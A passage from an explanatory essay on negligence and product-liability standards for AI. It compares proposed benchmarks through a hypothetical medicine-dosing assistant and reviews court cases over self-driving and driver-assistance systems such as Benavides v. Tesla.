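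Abbott supports this with an example in which a human driver and a computer driver each cover 10 billion miles. The human causes one death per 100 million miles and the computer one per billion, so together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would cut the total to 101, but replacing the human with a second copy of the existing computer would cut it to 20. Similarly, in the dosing example, if people put 10 million questions to human advisers and 10 million to the assistant without its checker, 60 are injured. Adding the checker would reduce that to 54, while moving everyone to the unchecked assistant would reduce it to 20.

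The two can be combined, though, which would leave only 8 injuries. Abbott's argument also depends on liability being a large part of what keeps people from switching, but he accepts that it is one cost among many. Strict liability would add 40 cents in damages to the cost of each answer from the assistant with its checker, and that may not send many users back to a human adviser.

Abbott's rule may not be more lenient. Most American courts apply the risk-utility test to designs, and the 4 people hurt despite the checker would lose their claims under that test. Under Abbott's second step, they would win if a careful pharmacist would not have given the same answers. For blatant mistakes, judging the AI's act instead of its design comes close to strict liability, because good engineering is not a defense.

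William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on vehicle safety, reach a similar test without Abbott's first step. Their *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) proposes statutes that would create a legal fiction called the "computer driver". Under the rules in their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a jury could find the computer driver negligent whenever it took less care than an attentive and unimpaired human would have taken in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would pay. If a self-driving car ran a red light and killed a pedestrian, her family would have to prove only what they would against a human driver. A motorcyclist had already alleged in *Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018) that a car itself drove negligently.

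Koopman argues in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that product liability should not be the only remedy for everyday crashes. Ordinary negligence claims would be cheaper and change existing law less. A statute would also keep these cases under state law. American states regulate drivers while the federal government regulates vehicle equipment, and a computer that drives is arguably both a driver and equipment. According to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), without such a statute American courts will decide claims case by case under general principles of tort and contract.

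Koopman also warns that a person who supervises an automated car can be blamed for the computer's failures. His rules therefore require the car to monitor its driver effectively, and they make the driver responsible for intervening only when she could reasonably be expected to know that she should. The same idea would suit the dosing assistant, because a nurse should probably notice a tenfold dose on the screen, while a parent might have no reason to.

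Chagal-Feferkorn (2021) objects to the same anomaly as Abbott: a patient's claim over a wrong diagnosis falls under different rules depending on whether a doctor or an algorithm made it. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that accounts for how human and algorithmic decisions differ. It could require more of the dosing assistant than of a pharmacist where memory matters, since software does not get tired, and less where the right answer depends on seeing the patient.

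### Treating the AI as an employee

Under vicarious liability, a pharmacy chain must pay when a pharmacist it employs carelessly gives a wrong dose, even if the chain trained and supervised her well. Anat Lior and several other scholars would extend this rule to AI, so that a developer or user is liable for anything the system does that would be a tort if a person did it. For the dosing assistant, this gives the same results as Widen and Koopman's test.

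The analogy has a formal problem because vicarious liability normally requires another person to have committed a tort. HSF Kramer reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law. A legislature could address this by creating a legal fiction that treats the AI as that person, as Widen and Koopman suggest for cars.

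Ramakrishnan's objections are more fundamental. Employers are liable only for what employees do in the course of their work. If an AI agent sent to buy party supplies starts an unrelated conversation and cheats a stranger, the fraud is arguably outside its job. Likewise, a model that someone downloads and runs at home no longer works for its developer in any ordinary sense.

He also thinks that asking whether the model was careless can produce arbitrary results. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made the answer up, a court could compare it to a professional who invents facts. If the answer came from a faulty database that the developer had attached, the model may have behaved reasonably, and the developer would then escape vicarious liability despite having chosen the database.

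Vicarious liability for a model's carelessness could also distort safety work. A developer worried about criminals using its model might train it to refuse suspicious requests, or might check users' identities before giving them access. The rule gives the developer a reason to prefer refusals, even if identity checks would prevent more harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably in releasing a model that might act dangerously. But many of his examples show only that vicarious liability cannot replace negligence. A victim could bring both claims, and he acknowledges that vicarious liability would help in some cases where negligence offers no remedy, such as a child's distress after a sexual conversation with a chatbot.

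### Proposals that judge the whole record

Geistfeld argued in 2017 that because the same operating system drives every car in a fleet, a court should treat the fleet as having one driver and examine the fleet's total performance rather than the circumstances of one crash. A manufacturer would satisfy its duty to design the system safely if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the car's yearly insurance premium. It would still be strictly liable if the hardware or software malfunctioned, and generally if someone hacked the car.

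The dosing assistant easily passes this test on its true error rate. If its developer gave the warning, it would owe nothing for a wrong answer from a fully functioning system. An equivalent of the insurance premium would be the expected harm per answer, $1 without the checker and 40 cents with it. Unless disclosing this figure led users to switch to a safer rival, the developer would save $4 million a year by leaving the checker out. A human benchmark therefore does not require a precaution that both the risk-utility test and the Hand formula would require.

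Proving the assistant's safety before release would be hard even if its true error rate were low. By the rule of three, the developer would have to check 120,000 answers and find none dangerous to show that the assistant errs less than half as often as human advisers. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a 70% chance of failing this test. A larger test that tolerated a few errors would be fairer. The developer might also have to repeat the test for each new version, because, as *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out, a software update can introduce a major safety problem into a system with a good record.

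Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks that comparing AI only with people sets the bar too low, and that there are often too few AI systems to compare with each other. He would consider an AI system negligent if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for all the people and AI systems that do the same kind of thing.

The combined rate includes the system's own injuries, but this does not affect who passes. If the system has an injury rate *a* and does a share *s* of the work, and everyone else has an average rate *o*, the combined rate is

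*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *o*,

and *a* exceeds this only when *a* is greater than *o*. A system is therefore negligent exactly when it does worse than the average of everyone else.

For the dosing assistant, the result depends on who else answers questions. Suppose its rivals all use the checker, which cuts their dangerous answers to 1 in 250,000, while human advisers still give 1 in 20,000. The assistant without a checker meets the standard as long as humans answer at least about 13% of the questions it doesn't handle itself. The standard tightens as AI spreads, as Diamantis intends, but for years it could excuse a developer that left out a cheap and well-known safeguard.

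### Using the machine as the benchmark

In a later stage of Abbott's proposal, courts would hold people to the machine's standard. Suppose a driver travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. If the same model of car under computer control would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. Abbott compares this with the rule in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), where an English court refused to lower the standard of care for a man of limited intelligence. The judge and scholar Oliver Wendell Holmes defended that rule by arguing that a "hasty and awkward" man's accidents trouble his neighbours as much as careless ones would.

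The victim would have to show that using the machine was practicable. A person would not be liable if no suitable machine existed, if she could not get one, if it cost too much, or if something such as a regulation required a human to do the work. A pharmacist with easy access to a reliable dosing assistant might then owe damages for missing a drug interaction that the assistant would have caught. People who did their best would still be liable for most of their accidents, which Abbott accepts in order to encourage safer methods.

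Courts would eventually judge machines against other machines as well, for example an Audi's stopping distance against a Volvo's. Abbott mentions several possible benchmarks, including the industry's customary, average or safest technology. If most developers leave out the checker, a customary or average benchmark would probably excuse the omission, but a benchmark set by the safest system would expose it if one comparable rival uses a checker.

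The table assumes that every injury followed a mistake a careful pharmacist would not have made, and that the developer gave the warning Geistfeld requires.

| Proposal | What the court compares | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott's first stage, Widen and Koopman, or vicarious liability | The wrong answer with a careful pharmacist's | Liable for 10 injuries | Liable for 4 injuries |
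| Geistfeld | The yearly record with human advisers' | Not liable | Not liable |
| Diamantis | The yearly record with everyone else's | Not liable until checked AI systems do most of the work | Not liable |
| Safest comparable system | The yearly record with the best rival's | Liable if a rival uses the checker | Not liable unless a rival does even better |

The safest-system benchmark compares systems' yearly records, so the safest system always passes. If every developer omitted a checker, the developer of the safest system would not be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand's court refused to excuse the omission of a precaution merely because a whole industry had omitted it. A court can avoid the problem by comparing the assistant with the same assistant plus a checker, but that comparison is the risk-utility test.

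The benchmark can be too strict for developers behind the leader. Suppose a wealthy rival installs the second checker, which costs $5 million a year and prevents only 2 more injuries. Every developer with one checker now falls short of the best system. Each would sensibly pay $4 million in damages rather than $5 million for the second checker. The benchmark would therefore work like strict liability for everyone but the leader.

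A court could instead test whether rival systems answer the victim's question correctly. Abbott thinks this kind of test is easier with machines than with imaginary reasonable people, because machines are more predictable. It would also help to prove causation. But systems trained in different ways tend to make different mistakes, so with enough rivals, one of them will nearly always give the right answer. Even the maker of the best system would be liable for almost every error. That maker is thus either immune or close to strictly liable, depending on whether the court compares overall records or single answers.

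The benchmark also changes with every release. Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, doubts that negligence can work for AI when the baseline for reasonable precautions keeps changing. If a rival halves its error rate in June, a court must decide whether an older assistant was already substandard in July. Abbott's practicability conditions for people could be adapted to give developers a fair time to catch up. A fixed human benchmark would be more predictable, but as the technology improved, developers would be held to a standard further below what they could achieve.

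### A safe record and a single blunder

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object to excusing a bad act because of a good average. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". Forty years of perfect driving do not excuse a driver who runs a red light while drunk. Her record may reduce her sentence, but it does not affect whether she is guilty. They think a car that halves the death rate should be judged no more leniently.

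Geistfeld's picture of the fleet as one driver suggests a reply. A person who runs a red light could have paid attention at that moment, but the dosing assistant had no such lapse. The same network produced the overdose and millions of good answers, and perhaps nobody knew how to remove the overdose without damaging the good answers. People also notice a machine's odd mistakes more readily than the ordinary human ones it avoids, and a test based only on whether a human would have made this mistake counts only the odd ones.

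This reply is a good reason not to call the developer careless, but a weaker reason to leave the victim uncompensated. Judging single acts need not disadvantage AI if courts judge people the same way. With the checker, the developer would owe 40 cents in damages per answer. Human advisers' dangerous answers would cause 50 injuries over the same 10 million questions, and if all those answers were careless too, the advisers would owe $5 per answer. The assistant would keep a large cost advantage because it is safer. This is consistent with the principle of legal neutrality that Abbott defends in *The Reasonable Robot*, under which the law should not, by default, discriminate between human and AI behaviour.

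In practice, the comparison may be less favourable to the assistant. Few people sue a relative for bad advice about a painkiller, but they are more likely to sue a developer, which has money and keeps records of what its system wrote. The developer could therefore pay for most of its system's mistakes while competing with human advice that almost never leads to a claim.

### Which humans, and which questions

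A benchmark based on human performance must specify which humans. The advisers in the dosing example include everyone whom users might otherwise ask. Suppose that pharmacists alone give one dangerous answer in 200,000. The assistant does worse than that without its checker and slightly better with it, so if the benchmark were pharmacists, the assistant would fail without the checker. Whether that is fair depends on what the assistant replaces. If most of its users would never have asked a pharmacist, a developer could lose in court despite having made all of those users safer.

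The comparison must also involve similar tasks. Koopman and Widen point out that in Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five, which is as large as the assistant's whole advantage over human advisers. If people ask the assistant about common painkillers and take complicated prescriptions to a pharmacist, much of that advantage could come from the assistant getting easier questions.

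Koopman and Widen describe another trap, which they call a risk subsidy. A manufacturer might sell a self-driving system only in new cars that have automatic emergency braking. Those cars crash less than the average car, which is older and often lacks such braking. Turning the self-driving system on could still make them less safe than leaving it off. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of an automation feature whose early users crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on, although their cars did much better than the national fleet. A fair test would therefore compare the computer with a human driving the same car.

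It is also unclear how much better than a person a machine should be. Geistfeld's twofold margin is well below what the public seems to want. In research that Koopman and Widen cite, people found self-driving cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly acceptable only if they were about a hundred times as safe. Jurors may therefore find a twofold margin hard to accept, though courts need not adopt a public preference as a legal standard.

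### When nobody does the same job

The comparison is even harder with general-purpose systems. Ramakrishnan calls this the baseline problem. He imagines a general assistant that runs a house and malfunctions so badly that the house burns down. No human job is similar enough to provide a normal rate of fires for comparison. In another example, a coding agent is told to build a near-perfect copy of a banned video platform and fills it with illegal pornography it generated. No group of people rebuilds entire platforms on request, so there is no normal error rate to compare with the agent's.

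Comparing the agent with other AI systems does not solve the problem. A court would have to decide whether to compare it with models that have the same architecture, use similar computing power, or do similar work. It would also have to choose between comparing models alone and comparing complete systems, including the tools another company added. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose. Diamantis's combined benchmark helps when there are few similar AI systems, but it still requires a recognisable type of conduct that people and machines share.

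Even where AI can be compared with humans, the comparison can gradually become less useful as people come to rely on the AI. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a diagnostic model that nearly all competent doctors use. Their error rate then includes the model's mistakes, so the model can hardly fall below their standard. If 90% of human advisers simply repeat the dosing assistant's answers, human advisers as a group give about 1.4 dangerous answers per 100,000, compared with the assistant's 1. If an update tripled the assistant's rate to 3, the advisers' rate would rise to 3.2, and the assistant would still pass.

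Researchers could reduce this circularity by testing some pharmacists without AI, or by keeping a benchmark from before the assistant became popular. Neither would help for long with questions about new drugs. The baseline problem is less serious for narrow uses than for open-ended agents. A court can define "answering questions about medicine doses" well enough to collect records and hire experts, even when the same model also writes software. It should then compare only the answers about doses, so that the model's programming skill does not offset its dosing errors.

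For tasks with no good comparison, Rachum-Twaig proposes replacing the benchmark with a list of duties. A company would have to monitor its system, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and patching the system. A company that failed to do this would be liable. If it complied, the victim would have to prove negligence in the usual way and could not rely on products liability. A court could apply these duties to Ramakrishnan's burning house without knowing how often a human housekeeper starts a fire. The duties would also cover a dosing assistant that keeps recommending an old tablet strength because nobody updated it. But a developer could meet all of them and still leave out a worthwhile safeguard that was not on the list, such as the checker.

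### Moving risk from one group to another

An AI system can reduce harm on average while increasing the danger to some people. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They expect the public to reject such cars, and they want developers to minimise any shift of risk, particularly onto vulnerable groups.

Abbott would let a supplier qualify for his more lenient rule even if its AI shifted some risk from one group to another. If self-driving cars had fewer collisions overall than human drivers but hit white cars more often, the supplier would still qualify, as long as the collisions with white cars were not unusually harmful. The owner of a white car could then still win by showing that a careful person would have avoided the collision. She could not make that argument under Geistfeld's fleet test, although he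 would allow a negligence claim against a manufacturer that did not treat buyers and bystanders equally in its design.

The dosing assistant could have the same problem. Suppose that 50 of the human advisers' 500 dangerous answers concern children, compared with 80 of the assistant's 100. The assistant gives a fifth as many dangerous answers overall, but more that endanger children. A court would find the assistant below the human standard only if it compared children's doses separately instead of comparing whole records.

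Separate comparisons also need some limit. Suppose a plaintiff's expert tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, and the assistant is no worse than people for any of them. There is still about a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to be worse off. Courts could reduce such false alarms by choosing the groups in advance, starting with those who are easily hurt or cannot choose whether to use the system, such as children, who meet both conditions.

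### Britain separates permission from compensation

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a human benchmark, but not as a test for damages. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim to make those vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The wording resembles the Road Traffic Act 1988, quoted in Balcombe's presentation for the International Telecommunication Union, under which driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver.

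This benchmark is more demanding than the average driver's record, but the Waymo comparisons showed that it is also harder to measure. Koopman and Widen note that in 2022 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reforms, also advised against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

A different law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for injuries and for most property damage. The victim does not have to show that the car drove worse than a person or that it had a defect. Her payment may be lower if she was partly at fault. The insurer can then try to recover its money from anyone else who is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer, so companies argue about defect or carelessness among themselves. *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (Glassbrook,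 Northey and Milligan, 2019) explains that outside the Act, the injured person has to prove negligence against a driver in the ordinary way.

No similar scheme exists for chatbots, but the dosing example suggests how one might work. A regulator could allow assistants that are at least as safe as careful pharmacists and require their developers to buy insurance that covers every injury the assistants cause. The insurer would pay victims without requiring them to prove a defect. If the insurer could measure the checker's effect, it would lower a developer's premium by about $6 million a year once the developer installed the checker, which is more than the checker costs. But if it could not measure the effect and charged every developer the same premium, the developer would again save money by leaving the checker out.

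## What courts have decided about self-driving and driver-assistance systems

The United States has no equivalent of Britain's insurance scheme for self-driving cars, so people hurt by automated vehicles sue under ordinary tort law, and their lawyers have to choose which of its tests to rely on. Most of these claims settle. The best-known verdicts concern driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises, rather than driverless cars.

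### A car accused of careless driving

In December 2017, General Motors was testing a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco with a backup driver on board. Oscar Nilsson, who was riding a motorcycle behind it, said in his complaint that the Bolt began to change lanes, then swerved back as he moved forward and knocked him down. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, he alleged negligence but no product defect, and his lawyers claimed that the car itself had driven carelessly. Widen and Koopman now propose a statute that would establish this kind of claim. GM settled in 2018, before a judge ruled on whether a car can be negligent or a jury compared the Bolt with a careful driver.

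### Two trials that Tesla won

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The Society of Automotive Engineers classifies it as Level 2, meaning the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

Justine Hsu was using Autopilot on a Los Angeles street in 2019 when her Tesla Model S swerved into a curb and the airbag broke her jaw. She blamed the design of both Autopilot and the airbag. Tesla answered that it had told drivers in the manual not to use Autopilot on city streets. In April 2023 a jury awarded her nothing, and jurors told reporters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself.

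The first trial over a death allegedly caused by Tesla's Autopilot took place in Riverside, California, in 2023. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway at 65 miles an hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were badly hurt. The passengers and Lee's estate sued for $400 million, saying that Autopilot had suddenly steered the car off the road. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that Autopilot may not have been on. In October, nine of the twelve jurors found that the car did not have a manufacturing defect.

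That theory was hard to prove, because if Tesla's software could issue a wrong steering command, every car with that software had the same weakness. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of whether Autopilot was well designed.

### The crash at Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* was the first case in which a federal jury held Tesla liable for a death involving Autopilot. The fullest account of the facts is in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims could go to trial.

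On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Autosteer kept working. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it as the car approached a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car drove through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

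The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and never applied the emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut off and showed a message on the screen.

McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, each of which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive after repeated warnings. He had learned to get around them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

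### The claims that reached the jury

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo made four claims: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Bloom dismissed the last two.

The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. They argued that mistakes in AI software might still count as manufacturing defects because experts had not settled how to classify them. Judge Bloom called the argument "specious". In Florida, a flaw shared by a whole product line is not a manufacturing defect. By that reasoning, a wrong answer from a language model that all customers share would not be one either.

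The misrepresentation claim failed because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. The need to show reliance could be a serious obstacle for any bystander who blames a company's marketing, but Tesla's marketing still mattered to the other claims.

The design claim concerned Tesla's safeguards for the steering and braking system. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The plaintiffs' experts pointed out that General Motors already did this with its Super Cruise system. They also said that Tesla's driver monitoring was too weak and that the company could have suspended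 McGee's access for a week after three strikeouts.

The car's failure to react to what it had detected was a weaker part of the plaintiffs' case. Tesla said its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one, and that no other car on the market would have stopped. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' two experts, thought the car had malfunctioned but could not tell whether the braking had failed on its own or Autopilot had suppressed it. The other, Alan Moore, thought an alarm or braking at the moment of detection would have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but he never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have triggered.

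Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash, and the experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone without Autopilot. Judge Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause. If Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, jurors could find that a better design would probably have kept McGee's attention on the road.

### Warnings that nobody read

Under Florida law, manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers, so the failure-to-warn claim depended on whether the danger was obvious. Tesla said everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious.

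McGee knew he was responsible for the car, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Judge Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is in charge but trusts his first mate to step in. A person can therefore accept responsibility for a system's work without understanding how it is likely to fail.

She also held that the car's on-screen messages might not be adequate warnings. They told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so they were closer to instructions. The manual mentioned both, but McGee had not read it. Failing to read it would ordinarily defeat a claim in Florida. However, the plaintiffs' expert said that the electronic manual was hard to find, and jurors could decide whether Tesla was to blame for that.

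### Which test of defect the court used

Florida accepts both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-utility test. Judge Bloom set out both and allowed the design claim to proceed without choosing between them. The defence law firm WSHB reads her order as finding enough evidence under both tests, which goes somewhat further than her wording.

The plaintiffs had offered evidence for both tests. Tesla's publicity bore on what an ordinary driver would expect, and General Motors' system was a feasible alternative design. It is harder to tell which test the jury relied on. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued for a new trial if any one of the theories on which the jury was instructed lacked sufficient evidence. Jurors could therefore have reached the same verdict on different theories, so *Benavides* is poor evidence that either test is better for plaintiffs.

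### Safety statistics as marketing

Tesla had published a safety report that purported to show that its cars were far safer with Autopilot on. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had said that Autopilot would have saved about half a million lives if everyone had it. Under Geistfeld's fleet test, a court would treat such figures, if properly collected, as evidence for the manufacturer. Judge Bloom instead listed the report and Musk's claim among the statements that could lead an average consumer to trust Autopilot too much. The plaintiffs disputed the report's accuracy and cited it in support of punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

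McGee did not need to have seen any of these statements. Whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would think, so general publicity was relevant even though McGee did not believe that Musk's claims had affected his purchase. The publicity included a video in which the car seemed to drive itself. A Tesla engineer later admitted that the company had staged it, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025).

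In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge limited the evidence jurors could hear about other crashes. According to Midpage (2025), a legal research service, she allowed evidence of three similar crashes but excluded a collection of 229 incidents because the plaintiffs had given too little detail about them. A week later she admitted 211 crash reports held by the federal road-safety regulator, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a possible danger (Midpage, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2025). This limit was sensible because the reports gave no crash rate.

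### A third of the blame

In the *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*, Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused to exclude the Level 2 classification, so Tesla could tell jurors that Level 2 systems leave the driver responsible. On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla.

Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, with $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The full loss must therefore have been about $129 million. McGee had already settled with both plaintiffs, and Tesla did not have to pay his share. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

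The fault split would have mattered far more if McGee had sued. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. McGee could therefore have recovered nothing on the same jury findings that produced $243 million for bystanders.

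Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only for a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Earlier in 2025, a state appeals court refused to allow them in *Tesla v. Banner*, another fatal Autopilot case, because the evidence indicated that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards. Judge Bloom thought the *Benavides* plaintiffs had better evidence. The NTSB had warned Tesla, other manufacturers had shown that restrictions were possible, and Tesla could have added them. The jury may also have reacted to suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data, which would be unrelated to the design.

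Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. Without punitive damages, refusing would have saved the company about $17 million, not counting legal fees.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. In July, while Tesla's appeal was still pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. According to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026), they argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the judge had failed to apply Florida's limit on punitive damages of three times compensatory damages.

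That limit reduces the punitive award only if the court triples Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Three times the full loss would be about $387 million, well above what the jury awarded in punitive damages. Tesla also argued in its motion that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of that share, and that Florida law allows none in this case. The table shows what Tesla would pay under each result if the compensatory award stayed the same.

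| Result | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $200 million | $243 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | none | $43 million |

A 2026 Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it stalled in committee in March.

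### The claims that settled

Some of the clearest errors by automated vehicles never reached a jury. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had not been watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

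In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then misclassified the type of collision and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise also paid fines for failing to tell regulators about the dragging, but those fines did not address whether the car was defective.

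Tesla has settled similar claims. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when Autopilot steered his car into a highway barrier in California. His family's case settled in April 2024, just before trial. In February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot going about 70 miles an hour hit a fire truck parked across a California highway, killing Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez and seriously injuring his brother. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed in the resulting lawsuit and described the name "Autopilot" as misleading, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla settled confidentially in September 2026, before the case went to a jury. In June, it had settled another case over a pedestrian's death involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving system.

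Marketing can also lead to lawsuits without a crash. In August 2025 a federal court let some Tesla buyers sue as a group over the company's promises about self-driving. The court reasoned that buyers were very likely to have seen these promises, because Tesla sells through its own website rather than independent dealers (Tushnet 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

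Claims against fully driverless services may involve more than driving. In 2025, Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist, sued Waymo after a passenger opened a robotaxi's door into her path. Her complaint concerns where the car stopped and whether its system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists worked.

### What the verdicts have in common

In the three Tesla trials, the winning plaintiffs focused on where drivers could use the system, how Tesla monitored drivers and what it told the public. The plaintiffs in Riverside, who blamed a sudden steering error, lost. This fits the idea that juries are more willing to blame a company for how it markets an automated system, or restricts and monitors its use, than for a single mistake by the system.

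But three trials are weak support for it. Hsu was also using Autopilot on a road Tesla said it was not intended for, and she lost. The victims in *Benavides* were bystanders who had done nothing wrong, whereas Hsu was the driver, and the driver in Riverside had been drinking. The *Benavides* jury also heard that the car had detected the Tahoe but had not braked, and nobody can tell how much that influenced the verdict.

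The settlements partly suggest the opposite. Uber's system failed to identify correctly what it had detected, and the company settled almost at once. Companies have the most reason to settle claims they expect to lose, so if juries would readily punish obvious driving errors, few cases involving such errors would reach a verdict. However, a settlement is not an admission of liability, and a company may pay to avoid publicity even when its legal position is strong.

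Plaintiffs also have a practical reason to focus on what surrounds the software, and that reason grows stronger as the software becomes harder to understand. An expert can explain a missing road restriction by pointing to a competitor that has one, but Cummings could not determine which of Tesla's interacting systems had failed to brake.

### From cars to general-purpose AI

The closest parallel to the Card Sound Road case would involve a chatbot that readily answers questions about doses even though its terms of use say it does not give medical advice. Like Tesla, its developer has identified a use as unsuitable and left it available. A plaintiff could propose refusal as the alternative design and cite any rival chatbot that refuses. But the developer would have a better answer than Tesla had, because it has to separate dangerous medical questions from harmless ones, and its filter will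 make mistakes. Tesla's software could already detect when the car was off the highway, since it lowered the speed limit there. A developer that sells an assistant specifically for dosing questions cannot call those questions an unsuitable use.

The argument about monitoring applies more easily to hosted AI assistants. Their developers often have a record of what users asked and how they used the answers. If the record showed that a user had repeatedly dismissed warnings, a jury could ask why the developer did nothing, much as the *Benavides* plaintiffs asked about McGee's 23 strikeouts. Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring chatbot conversations than to monitoring driving, because people confide in chatbots.

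Publishing an error rate can create legal risk. If the developer of the dosing assistant truthfully advertised that it is five times safer than human advisers, the claim would help under Geistfeld's fleet test, but a plaintiff could argue, as in *Benavides*, that it persuaded people to stop checking the answers. The developer could reduce this risk by also publishing the number of dangerous answers. A bare notice that AI can make mistakes resembles the messages on McGee's screen, which gave him instructions but no explanation of what could happen if he did not follow them.

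Dividing fault may also weaken a developer's incentive to add safeguards. Leaving out the checker causes 6 extra injuries, or $6 million of harm. If juries blamed users for 67% of it, as they blamed McGee, the developer would owe about $2 million, which is $2 million less than the checker's $4 million cost. Compensatory damages would exceed that cost only if the developer's share of fault were more than two-thirds. These figures assume that all the victims are bystanders, such as children whose parents asked the questions. The developer would owe less if some victims were users, because in most states users who were mostly at fault would recover nothing.

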